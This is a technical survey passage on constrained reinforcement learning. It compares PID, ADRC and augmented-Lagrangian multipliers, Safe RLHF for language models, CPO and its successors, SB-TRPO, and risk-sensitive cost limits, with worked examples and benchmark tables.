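Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier lets many policies exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect. These violations matter if the robot trains in the real world. They propose the opposite remedy, a multiplier that reacts sooner.

The classical multiplier is proportional to the running sum of past overspending, which control engineers call integral control. It reacts late because the sum keeps growing until the overspending stops, and then comes down only after a period of underspending. Stooke and colleagues add the other two terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard device in industry:

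m = max(0, K_I·I + K_P·(C − d) + K_D·D).

Here I is the running sum of cost minus budget, with a floor at 0, and D is the rise in cost since the last round, or 0 if the cost fell. The proportional term responds to the current excess over the budget, and the derivative term responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the budget.

The proportional term supplies the missing friction. In the two-route example, it changes the equation to

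p″ = −ab(p − 0.5) − aK_P·p′,

so the swings die away, p settles at 0.5 and m at 4. The last policy is then the coin toss that solves the problem. This depends on the policy moving gradually. If step 1 found the best route exactly each time, the robot would still jump between the two.

Stooke and colleagues ran their experiments in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals among hazards. With integral control alone, the cost overshot or oscillated in most environments. A much larger K_I stopped the oscillation but reduced the return, because the multiplier swung between extremes. Proportional control damped most of the oscillation while keeping returns high over a wide range of K_I. In one of the harder tasks, with a four-legged robot, the derivative term also removed the overshoot.

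Two further changes are meant to keep learning stable. Dividing the penalised objective by 1 + m stops a large multiplier from causing huge policy updates. Rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient keeps the controller settings usable when the scale of the rewards changes, which also changes the right multiplier. With this rescaling, learning curves were nearly identical when rewards were multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

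*Saute RL* (2022), however, reports no significant difference between the PID multiplier and a classical one, even after considerable tuning. On one car navigation task, both had an average return of 2.91. The average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 with the classical multiplier, but the worst 1% of episodes cost at least 83 and 64 respectively, so damping the average cost over training does not necessarily make bad episodes rarer.

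In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that PID multipliers are too sensitive to their settings. They borrow active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything unpredictable, including noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance. A small additional calculation, called the observer, estimates this disturbance from the cost and its rate of change, and the multiplier compensates for it.

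ADRC also replaces the budget with a temporary one that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly toward the real budget, so the multiplier doesn't have to correct the whole excess at once. For example, if the cost starts at a steady 60, the real budget is 25 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, the temporary budget is about 51 after 10 updates and 26 after 50.

The ADRC multiplier is again a weighted sum of the overspending, its running total and its rate of change, apart from a small correction for the curve of the temporary budget. With a constant budget, it is a PID multiplier whose three weights come from a different set of parameters. ADRC therefore adds only the moving budget and a rule that sets the observer's speed during training. The experiments fit this reading. On a racing car task with PPO, the full method exceeded the budget in 33% of training, against 79% for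 PID. Removing the moving budget raised ADRC's figure to 65%, and removing the automatic observer setting raised it to 54%.

The main experiments tested each multiplier with four learning algorithms on two tasks: pushing a box with a car and driving a racing car to goals. PPO and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) learn from fresh data, while DDPG and TD3 reuse stored data. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the budget.

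| Algorithm and task | Classical | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO, racing | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO, pushing | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO, racing | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG, pushing | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| DDPG, racing | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3, pushing | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3, racing | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, although its advantage was very small for DDPG and TD3 on the racing task. Even its best result was over budget in 29% of training, which would be unacceptable if each violation injured someone. ADRC still needs tuning. Raising one control gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the violation rate on the racing task from 20% to 70%, though this was below the 79% for PID. The trained policies were also better than those trained with PID. On a swimming task with TRPO, the final violation rate fell from 38% with PID to 12% with ADRC, while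 the reward rose from 28.7 to 36.3.

### Augmented Lagrangians and the last policy

Lu and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the last policy itself. They use the augmented Lagrangian, an optimisation method from the late 1960s that adds a quadratic penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian. For a single cost, the objective is

J(π) − [max(0, m + β(C(π) − d))² − m²] / (2β),

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. At any moment, the policy gradient is that of an ordinary agent that pays max(0, m + β(C(π) − d)) per unit of cost. The price thus includes current overspending, much like the proportional term in PID control. The difference is that the price now changes during step 1, as the policy itself changes.

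This removes the tie. In the two-route example, the best policy for a given m takes the short route with probability

p = 0.5 + (4 − m)/β,

cut off at 0 and 1. At m = 4 the coin toss is the only optimum. With β = 4 and the update used by Lu and colleagues, which adds β/2 times the overspending to m here, the multiplier goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and so on towards 4. The corresponding values of p are 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. Each new policy is at least as close to the solution as the one before, so the operator can keep the last and discard the rest.

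This makes step 1 harder. The charge per unit of cost depends on the policy, so the problem is no longer an MDP with a fixed reward, and the usual convergence proofs for policy gradients do not apply. Lu and colleagues solve it by returning to occupancy measures, in which the augmented objective is concave. They prove that, for a small finite CMDP, the last policy comes within ε of the optimum and of the budget after a number of gradient evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁶. Halving the error can therefore take 64 times as many evaluations. The proof requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state, and the bound gets much worse if any state's chance is small. A similar result holds for policies that are log-linear in a set of features, if the features are good enough, but not for neural networks in general. Other methods converge faster on small finite problems, but Lu and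 colleagues note that these methods do not extend to large ones.

In a grid world with 21 states and a cliff to avoid, their method approached the optimum smoothly while a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. They also trained neural networks on three simulated robots with a cost limit of 25, using 10 million samples and five random seeds per method. The table compares PPO-Lagrangian with the augmented Lagrangian, with step 1 of the latter done by softmax policy mirror ascent, another policy gradient method.

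| Robot | Augmented: return | Augmented: cost minus limit | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost minus limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,202 | −2.7 | 3,224 | −5.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,933 | −0.7 | 3,010 | −7.7 |
| Hopper | 1,687 | −6.1 | 1,675 | −6.6 |

The returns are about the same, and PPO-Lagrangian stayed further below the limit on all three robots. Lu and colleagues describe their augmented method as the most consistent at meeting the constraint, but the worst results only partly support this. On the ant, the augmented method's worst result was 7.2 over the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 2.3 under. On the hopper, the augmented method's worst was 2.7 under and PPO-Lagrangian's was 7.7 over. Lu and colleagues also removed the division by 1 + m from the baselines because it has no theoretical support, so PPO-Lagrangian may do better as people normally use it. The proof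 is a stronger argument for the augmented method than these scores are.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. Its distribution over actions can have several separate peaks, unlike the usual bell curve. When the ordinary Lagrangian guided the refinement, the multiplier and the cost fluctuated during training. Adding the quadratic term made both much steadier, and the method met the cost limit on every task tested. The term brought no consistent improvement to an agent with a bell-curve policy, so the gain seems to depend also on the type of policy.

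Their version applies the quadratic penalty to each action separately, whereas a CMDP budget limits an average. They state that the optimal policy stays the same, but this appears to fail when the solution requires choosing randomly between actions. Suppose the budget in the two-route example is 0.25. At m = 4, the routes tie under the ordinary Lagrangian. For a moderate penalty strength ρ, the extra term subtracts 0.28ρ from the short route and only 0.03ρ from the long one, so the long route scores higher. The method then tends to keep every action within the budget, which a cautious operator may want, but this is a different problem from keeping the average within it.

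### The multiplier as memory

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues treat the oscillation as a usable solution and let it continue after training. In their earlier example with three places, no fixed multiplier determines the right policy, but switching between policies at the right times meets the requirements. Their method makes the multiplier part of the state.

During training, the agent encounters many combinations of environment state and multiplier m, and learns one policy π(a | s, m) that maximises the penalised reward at every m. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. During deployment, m starts at 0. The agent acts for a fixed number of steps, compares its costs with the budget, updates m and continues with the same network. The multiplier tracks how far the agent is over budget. In the two-route example, this method produces the alternating robot in the table, which does not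 need to flip a coin to choose a route.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the average cost over a single endless run meets the budget with probability 1. The average reward per step is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where B bounds the difference between the cost at any step and the budget. The proof assumes that the network has learned the best policy for every multiplier and that some policy stays strictly within all budgets. In their main experiment, an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

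Continuing ordinary primal-dual training during deployment would give similar averages, but the network would have to relearn its behaviour at each switch. In the example with three places, such a learner took about 8,000 rollouts of 10 steps to change its policy after the multiplier crossed the critical value, while the agent with the multiplier in its state switched at once.

The guarantee is weak over short runs. The robot in the table takes the short route in each of its first three rounds, so its average cost over those rounds is twice the budget. The operator must also be able to measure costs during deployment, which is not always possible when the cost is something like a customer's annoyance. On the other hand, the budget is needed only for the deployment update. In training it would only add the same constant to every policy's penalised reward, so it does not affect what the network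 learns.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) develops a related idea for agents that are still learning. The extra state variable tracks the accumulated constraint balance, and the method adjusts the reward at each step by the difference in a potential function between the old and new balances. Over a run, these differences add up to the potential at the start minus the potential at the end. An earlier method by Sootla and colleagues gives a reward of minus infinity once the balance is negative. The 2026 method keeps each change to the reward bounded, which makes it possible to bound both the reward lost and the budget overrun during learning.

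### A budget on harm for language models

The same update is used outside robotics to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, refusing a dangerous request is safe but not helpful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated the two and treated harm as a cost. They describe their work as the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

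Their annotators marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model to give the more harmful response the higher score, with harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below. The language model was the policy, with a prompt as the state and a full response as the action. PPO updated it on the reward minus the multiplier times the cost, and the multiplier rose or fell with the average cost.

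Dai and colleagues began with the requirement that every response have a cost of at most 0. They considered this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead and added an adjustable margin. This changes the constraint considerably, because harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9 have an average cost of 0.

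Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model they chose partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompts. They ran three rounds of labelling and training, and from the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses. Human evaluators found the final model significantly more helpful and more harmless than the original. The adaptive multiplier balanced the two aims better than fixed weights did. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset paper, applied the same method to Alpaca-7B and found that costs on adversarial prompts shifted downwards after training. This is weaker evidence than the human judgements because a learned cost model measured the shift. Both results are now mainly of historical interest, since a model that often gives harmful responses has plenty of room to improve.

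*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends this design to models that also take images. It estimates the expected cost with a moving average and updates the logarithm of the multiplier by adding αm times the average cost, where α is a learning rate and m is the multiplier. This keeps the multiplier positive without a floor, but the multiplier changes slowly when it is small. If α times the average cost is 0.1, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 10% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 1%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, which removes the need to update a multiplier but means someone must again choose the penalty's size.

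*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors, both by Chittepu and colleagues, that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF (2025) requires the safety constraint to hold with high confidence, so a lucky estimate of the average is not enough. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which more directly addresses the problem of harmless responses offsetting harmful ones. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues (2025), keeps the safety constraint but replaces the reinforcement learning loop with supervised learning.

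All three still encode the trade-off between reward and cost in the model's weights. LARA, the method proposed in the 2026 paper, calibrates the decoding procedure and then applies the trade-off while the model generates its response, without changing the weights.

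## Constraining each policy update, and how the methods compare

*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Lagrangian methods don't bound violations during training, because the multiplier lags behind the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) proposed applying the budget to every update. Its algorithm, CPO, uses data the agent has already collected to predict the cost of each candidate policy, then picks the best one whose predicted cost is within the budget.

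### One CPO update

The cost of a policy that the agent has never run is hard to predict. For a current policy π and a candidate π′, an exact formula is

C(π′) = C(π) + (1/(1 − γ)) · average of A_C(s, a).

Here A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage of π, defined like the reward advantage but with future cost in place of future reward. The average is over the actions π′ chooses in the states π′ visits. The agent has no sample of those states, so CPO uses the states π visited. The result is called the surrogate cost, and CPO builds a surrogate reward the same way.

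Suppose a robot enters the food court on 10% of its runs and speeds on 10% of those visits, at a cost of 1 each time. Its expected cost per run is 0.01. A candidate policy raises both probabilities to 20%, so its true expected cost is 0.04, but the surrogate cost is only 0.03. The surrogate includes the extra visits at the old rate of speeding and the extra speeding at the old rate of visits, but omits the extra speeding on the extra visits.

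This error is small if the two policies are similar, so CPO searches only within a trust region around the current policy. In this region, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the visited states, is at most a step size δ. With δ = 0.01, the probability of one of two equally likely actions can rise from 50% to about 57%.

For a neural network, even this restricted problem is too hard to solve exactly. CPO therefore treats the surrogates as linear in the network's parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic. Let x be the change in the parameters, g and b the gradients of the surrogate reward and cost, c the current cost minus the budget, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The update is then to

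maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The dual of this problem has only one variable for each cost and one for the trust region, however large the network is. CPO computes these multipliers from scratch at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier from one update to the next. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it would take too much computation. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method to approximate the products that involve the inverse.

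Suppose the policy has two parameters, the trust region is a circle of radius 1, g = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (1, 0), so only the first parameter affects the cost. Without a budget, the best step is (0.8, 0.6). If the policy is 0.6 under budget, the first parameter can rise by at most 0.6, and the best step is (0.6, 0.8). If the policy is 0.6 over budget, the best step is (−0.6, 0.8), which removes the excess and leaves the reward unchanged.

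If the policy is 2 over budget, no step inside the circle removes the excess. CPO then takes a recovery step, (−1, 0), which reduces the cost as much as the trust region allows, without regard to the reward. In either case, a line search then shrinks the step until the KL and surrogate cost limits hold on the sampled data.

In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also built in a safety margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state. This also gives the agent a warning before it incurs the actual cost.

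### How loose the guarantee is

If CPO could solve the update exactly, before the linear and quadratic approximations, the next policy would satisfy

C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state, ignoring its sign. The proof first bounds how far the visited states can shift. If the action probabilities of the two policies differ by v on average (in total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences), the shares of visits differ by at most 2γv/(1 − γ) in total. Each unit of that difference can change the average advantage by at most ε, and the formula for C(π′) multiplies the average by 1/(1 − γ). A standard inequality limits v to √(δ/2), and the product of these terms is the excess over d.

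With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so with these values the bound rules out no policy. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with budgets between 0.1 and 10. At the same ε, the permitted excess would be about 563, and the largest possible discounted cost would be 200.

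Smaller steps tighten the bound slowly because δ is under a square root. Cutting the excess from 140 to 1 at a fixed ε would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. In practice, ε also shrinks as the policies become more alike, so δ would not have to shrink as much. Still, Achiam and colleagues derived an update that in theory keeps every policy within the budget, but did not use it because its steps would be too small.

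The theorem gives a reason to expect small violations from small steps, but the evidence that they are small has to come from experiments. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) claims that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training once the policy is within budget, which is therefore too strong.

In the first experiments with CPO, Achiam and colleagues trained a point-like robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone. They also trained the first two to gather apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit, almost exactly so in the simpler tasks. A primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot the limit or overcorrected. On the ant's circle task, it roughly met the constraint until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350, after which the multiplier did not adjust fast enough. Starting with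 a multiplier of 1,000 kept the point robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

### Projection, closed-form updates, barriers and clipped penalties

CPO's recovery step does not optimize reward at all, and its second-order calculations are complicated. Most related methods change one or both of these features.

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits the update in two. The method, PCPO, first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, then projects the policy to the nearest point that meets the linearised budget. In the two-parameter example, the first step is always (0.8, 0.6). The final step is (0.6, 0.6) when the policy is 0.6 under budget, (−0.6, 0.6) when it is 0.6 over, and (−2, 0.6) when it is 2 over. PCPO needs no separate recovery step, but the projection can carry the policy well outside the trust region,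 where the linear approximation is less reliable. The worst-case bound is the same as CPO's for a policy within budget, but grows with the excess when the policy is over budget.

Yang and colleagues reported about 15% more reward and 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods, averaged over four tasks. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, objected that PCPO does not consistently beat CPO in those same results. They also listed three sources of error in CPO, namely limited samples, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of H. Their method, FOCOPS, removes the last two by first ignoring the network. If the policy could assign any probability to any action, the best update would be

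new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp[(A(s, a) − m·A_C(s, a)) / τ],

where A is the reward advantage, m the price of cost and τ a temperature that keeps the update small. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this ideal policy, using gradients alone.

Suppose the robot in the two-route example takes each route half the time and τ is 2. The formula raises the probability of the short route to 88% at m = 0, lowers it to 27% at m = 6, and leaves it at 50% at m = 4, the optimal multiplier. The worst-case bound applies to the ideal policy, which the network only approximates. In practice, FOCOPS also keeps τ fixed and adjusts m by the usual multiplier update, so it is closer to the Lagrangian methods than its derivation suggests.

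IPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, adds a barrier term, log(d − C(π))/t, to the objective of PPO, where t sets how sharp the barrier is. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, the objective becomes 6 + 4p + log(0.5 − p)/t. Its maximum is at p = 0.5 − 1/(4t), or 0.4875 when t = 20. The robot then earns 7.95, which is 0.05 below the constrained optimum of 8. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' theorem that the gap is at most the number of constraints divided by t. The barrier also breaks the tie between the routes, because the penalty for each extra unit of cost rises smoothly as the cost approaches the budget.

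However, the logarithm is undefined once the policy is over budget. According to *CSPO*, IPO needs a starting policy that already meets the constraints. C-TRPO, by Milosevic and colleagues (2024), builds a barrier into the distance measure so the trust region contains only safe policies. But it too needs a recovery phase when an error takes the policy over budget.

P3O, the method in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), allows policies that exceed the budget but penalizes them. It subtracts κ times the predicted excess from the objective. It also clips the reward and cost terms, as PPO does, to discourage large changes in the policy. In the two-route example, the objective is 6 + 4p − κ·max(0, p − 0.5), and any κ above 4 puts the maximum at p = 0.5. This works because the penalty applies only to the average cost above the budget, unlike a fixed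 penalty on every trip. The designer still has to choose κ without knowing this threshold. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) combines the two approaches by approximating C-TRPO with a clipped penalty.

When the policy is over budget, *CSPO* adds a correction to the ordinary multiplier, proportional to the excess divided by the squared length of the cost gradient. If the excess is 5 and the gradient has length 10, a parameter change of length 0.5 should remove it. If the gradient has length 1, the change would need to have length 5. A uniform penalty overshoots when the gradient is large and recovers slowly when it is small. Without this scaling, the method is an ordinary multiplier with a quadratic penalty, much like an augmented Lagrangian.

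### Benchmarks with a positive budget

Two years after co-writing the CPO paper, Achiam worked with Ray and Amodei on the Safety Gym study, which introduced PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian as baselines. *CSPO* cites that study as evidence that simpler first-order methods, which use only gradients, can match or beat second-order ones such as CPO. This was surprising because CPO had clearly been better than a primal-dual method at staying within the limit in the 2017 results. Ji and colleagues have since extended the tasks into a benchmark called Safety-Gymnasium, which most recent papers use.

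*CSPO* compares 12 methods on nine of these tasks with a budget of 25. In the locomotion tasks, a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, it must reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table gives the return for six tasks, with the cost in brackets, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 training epochs and five seeds.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | C-TRPO | IPO |
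|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,043 (18.0) | 3,124 (26.6) |
| Hopper, running | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,597 (23.2) | 186 (27.1) |
| Point, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) | 19.3 (24.8) | 23.4 (27.5) |
| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) | 23.1 (28.3) | 27.4 (27.1) |
| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) | 6.5 (28.9) | 7.9 (28.6) |
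| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.65 (34.8) | 1.13 (34.7) |

The methods designed to keep every update safe did not stay within the budget more reliably than PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a plain multiplier. CPO and C-TRPO each exceeded the budget on three of the four navigation tasks. IPO, whose barrier is supposed to impose an infinite penalty for crossing the limit, exceeded it on eight of the nine tasks. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four, mostly by less than 2. The PID multiplier did well on the locomotion tasks, but it earned a reward of only about 6 on each of the two goal tasks, where PPO-Lagrangian earned more than 20.

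CSPO was the only one of these methods to meet the budget on all nine tasks, and it usually had the highest return among those that met it. On the half-cheetah task, however, FOCOPS had a return of 2,871 at a cost of 20.3, compared with a return of 2,008 for CSPO. The strength of CSPO's correction is adjustable, and was set to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation.

Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. PPO-Lagrangian scored 607 with the hopper here, but 1,675 when Lu and colleagues tested it with a hopper and the same cost limit of 25. The implementation and training settings can evidently matter more than the choice of algorithm. The results do support the view that a Lagrangian method with a well-behaved multiplier is simpler than CPO and at least as good at these cost limits.

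### A budget of zero and SB-TRPO

If each unit of cost is an injury, the budget should be 0 instead of 25. Because costs are not negative, an expected cost of 0 means that violations have probability 0. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that existing methods handle this requirement badly. The measured cost is never below a budget of 0, so a Lagrangian multiplier can never fall, and the result depends heavily on its initial value. Much of CPO's training consists of recovery steps.

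Wagner and colleagues use a small example to show that recovery can trap the agent. A robot stands at a door, behind which one action earns a reward of 1 and the other risks an accident. The best policy always goes through and takes the safe action. If the robot starts with some chance of each action, CPO can reduce the cost by making the accident less likely behind the door or by making the robot less likely to go through. Going through more often would raise the cost, so no update increases that probability, and the policy becomes safe partly by avoiding the task. If the robot starts with a 50% chance of going through and γ is 0.99, its return can never exceed 0.495, although the best policy earns 0.99.

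SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires each update to achieve at least a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. Suppose the current cost is 10 and the lowest cost in the trust region is 6. With β = 0.75, the next policy must have a cost of at most 7, and the update picks the policy with the highest reward among those that qualify. With β = 1, the next policy would have to reach a cost of 6, which is CPO's recovery step. At the door, a β below 1 lets the update use more of the permitted policy change to avoid the dangerous action, and the update no longer has to make the robot stay outside.

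For finite MDPs, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value for any β above 0 and up to 1. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest value achievable by any policy with that lowest cost. They assume that every update is solved exactly.

The practical algorithm computes two trust-region steps, one that most improves reward and one that most reduces cost. It then mixes them, giving the cost step just enough weight to achieve the required cost reduction. A line search checks that the update stays within the KL limit and does not raise the surrogate cost. Small enough steps reduce the cost whenever its gradient is not zero. They also do not reduce the reward, provided β is below 1 and the angle between the cost step and the reward gradient is at most 90°.

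Mixing avoids a numerically fragile calculation, but it can leave part of the trust region unused. In the earlier two-parameter example with β = 0.75, the exact solution is (−0.75, 0.66), which lowers the reward by 0.20. The mixture, which is about 86% cost step, gives (−0.75, 0.08) and lowers the reward by 0.55. CPO's recovery step would lower it by 0.80. Reward and cost conflict strongly in this example, so the guarantee on reward does not apply.

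Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO against ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 20 million training steps and five seeds. They set the budget of every other method to 0. Average cost is a poor measure here, so they also reported the share of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The table gives both for four tasks.

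| Method | Car, circle | Car, pushing | Point, goals | Swimmer, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% safe | 0.38, 71% | 1.6, 68% | 48, 98% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5, 86% | −0.13, 65% | 1.3, 47% | 18, 57% |
| CPO | 0.96, 99% | −1.3, 93% | −1.3, 86% | −3.8, 99% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54, 97% | −1.2, 88% | −2.2, 88% | −18, 97% |
| FOCOPS | 8.1, 96% | 0.05, 72% | 2.2, 34% | 15, 88% |
| P3O | 7.1, 94% | 0.29, 76% | −0.02, 64% | 94, 88% |

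CPO and C-TRPO were often the safest, but mainly because their robots did little. Videos show the robots moving back and forth near the centre of the circle or avoiding the area with the goals. On the car's circle task, CPO's updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, while SB-TRPO's were mostly at 60° to 70° to the gradient. SB-TRPO earned a positive safe reward on all seven tasks and offered the best overall compromise, although P3O earned about twice as much with the swimmer at a somewhat lower safety rate.

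None of these methods gives a hard guarantee of safety. On the point robot's goal task, SB-TRPO had violations in about a third of episodes, and even CPO had them in about a seventh. Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy gradient estimates and to sparse costs, which give the robot no signal until it touches a hazard. They recommend additional safeguards at deployment and assume that training takes place in simulation, where accidents do no harm.

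The comparison partly depends on giving the other methods a budget of 0. With a budget of 15, C-TRPO's safe reward on the same goal task rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its share of safe episodes fell from 88% to 66%, which is close to SB-TRPO's result. On the swimming task, however, about 99% of C-TRPO's episodes had a violation with the same budget. A designer who wants strict safety can sometimes get a better policy by allowing a nonzero budget in training, but the right budget varies from task to task. With SB-TRPO, the designer chooses β instead, which Wagner and colleagues set to 0.75 throughout.

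The main version of SB-TRPO estimates advantages from observed returns, without a critic, which makes its updates about 25 times faster than CPO's. When Wagner and colleagues added critics and kept β at 0.75, the car's safe reward on the goal task rose from 1.4 to 5.9, but the share of safe episodes fell from 66% to 40%. Raising β to 0.8 lowered the safe reward to 2.3 and raised the share of safe episodes to 62%.

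### One policy for one problem

CPO and its relatives reach a policy in different ways, but like the ordinary Lagrangian methods, each trains one policy for one reward, one set of costs and one set of budgets. The budget enters every update, through c in CPO, the barrier in IPO or the excess in P3O, but the finished network does not take it as an input. If the operator halves the budget in the two-route example, the right probability for the short route falls from 50% to 25%, and the robot has to train again to learn it. SB-TRPO does not accept an arbitrary positive budget, because it always aims for the lowest achievable cost.

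The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues is a partial exception, because the operator can change its budget at deployment, though the reward and costs remain fixed. The critics that some methods train alongside the policy are also specific to the reward and costs used in training, and do not estimate what the agent could have achieved by pursuing another goal.

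## Stronger notions of safety than expected cost

Suppose one delivery policy brushes against a shopper on every run, at a cost of 1. Another injures someone on one run in 100, at a cost of 100, and touches nobody on the others. Both have an expected cost of 1, so both are feasible in a CMDP with a budget of 1, and the second is the better solution if its expected reward is slightly higher. Most people would want a safety limit that distinguishes the steady policy from the risky one. Let Z be the total cost of a run. The table applies four limits to both policies.

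| Limit | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| Z at least 2 on no more than 0.5% of runs | 0%, passes | 1%, fails |
| Mean of the worst 5% of runs at most 1 | 1, passes | 20, fails |
| Z at most 1 on every run | always 1, passes | up to 100, fails |

### Limits on the distribution of cost

The second row is a chance constraint, P(Z ≥ z₀) ≤ p, which bounds the probability that the cost reaches a threshold. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If any contact counts as a violation and p is 5%, the steady policy fails the constraint because it makes contact on every run, while the risky one passes. The size of a violation makes no difference, so the risky policy would still pass if the injury cost 10,000. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes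 this kind of limit as most useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a collision.

The third row limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst 1 − α share of runs. Its formula is

CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / (1 − α).

For the risky policy at α = 0.95, the minimum is at ν = 0 and equals 1/0.05 = 20. It is 10 at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99, while the steady policy has a CVaR of 1 at every level. CVaR equals the expected cost at α = 0 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 1.

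Both limits concern the total for a run, so the right action can depend on the cost the run has already accumulated. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a seven-state example in which the aim is to maximise the CVaR of reward, the mean of the worst outcomes. No policy that ignores history achieves a CVaR above 0.5, but one that also uses the previous state reaches 0.75. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the policy can use a running total instead of the whole history.

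Chow and colleagues therefore add the accumulated cost to the state and use a Lagrangian method that adjusts ν along with the policy. They prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy. Only runs that cost more than ν contribute to the penalty. At α = 0.95 this is about one run in twenty, so the algorithm learns about the constraint from a small part of its data.

### A budget for every run

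An almost-sure constraint requires Z ≤ d with probability 1. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, enforce it by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z′ = (z − c) / γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, this is simply what is left to spend. Once z falls below 0, a fixed penalty n replaces the normal reward at every step. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve.

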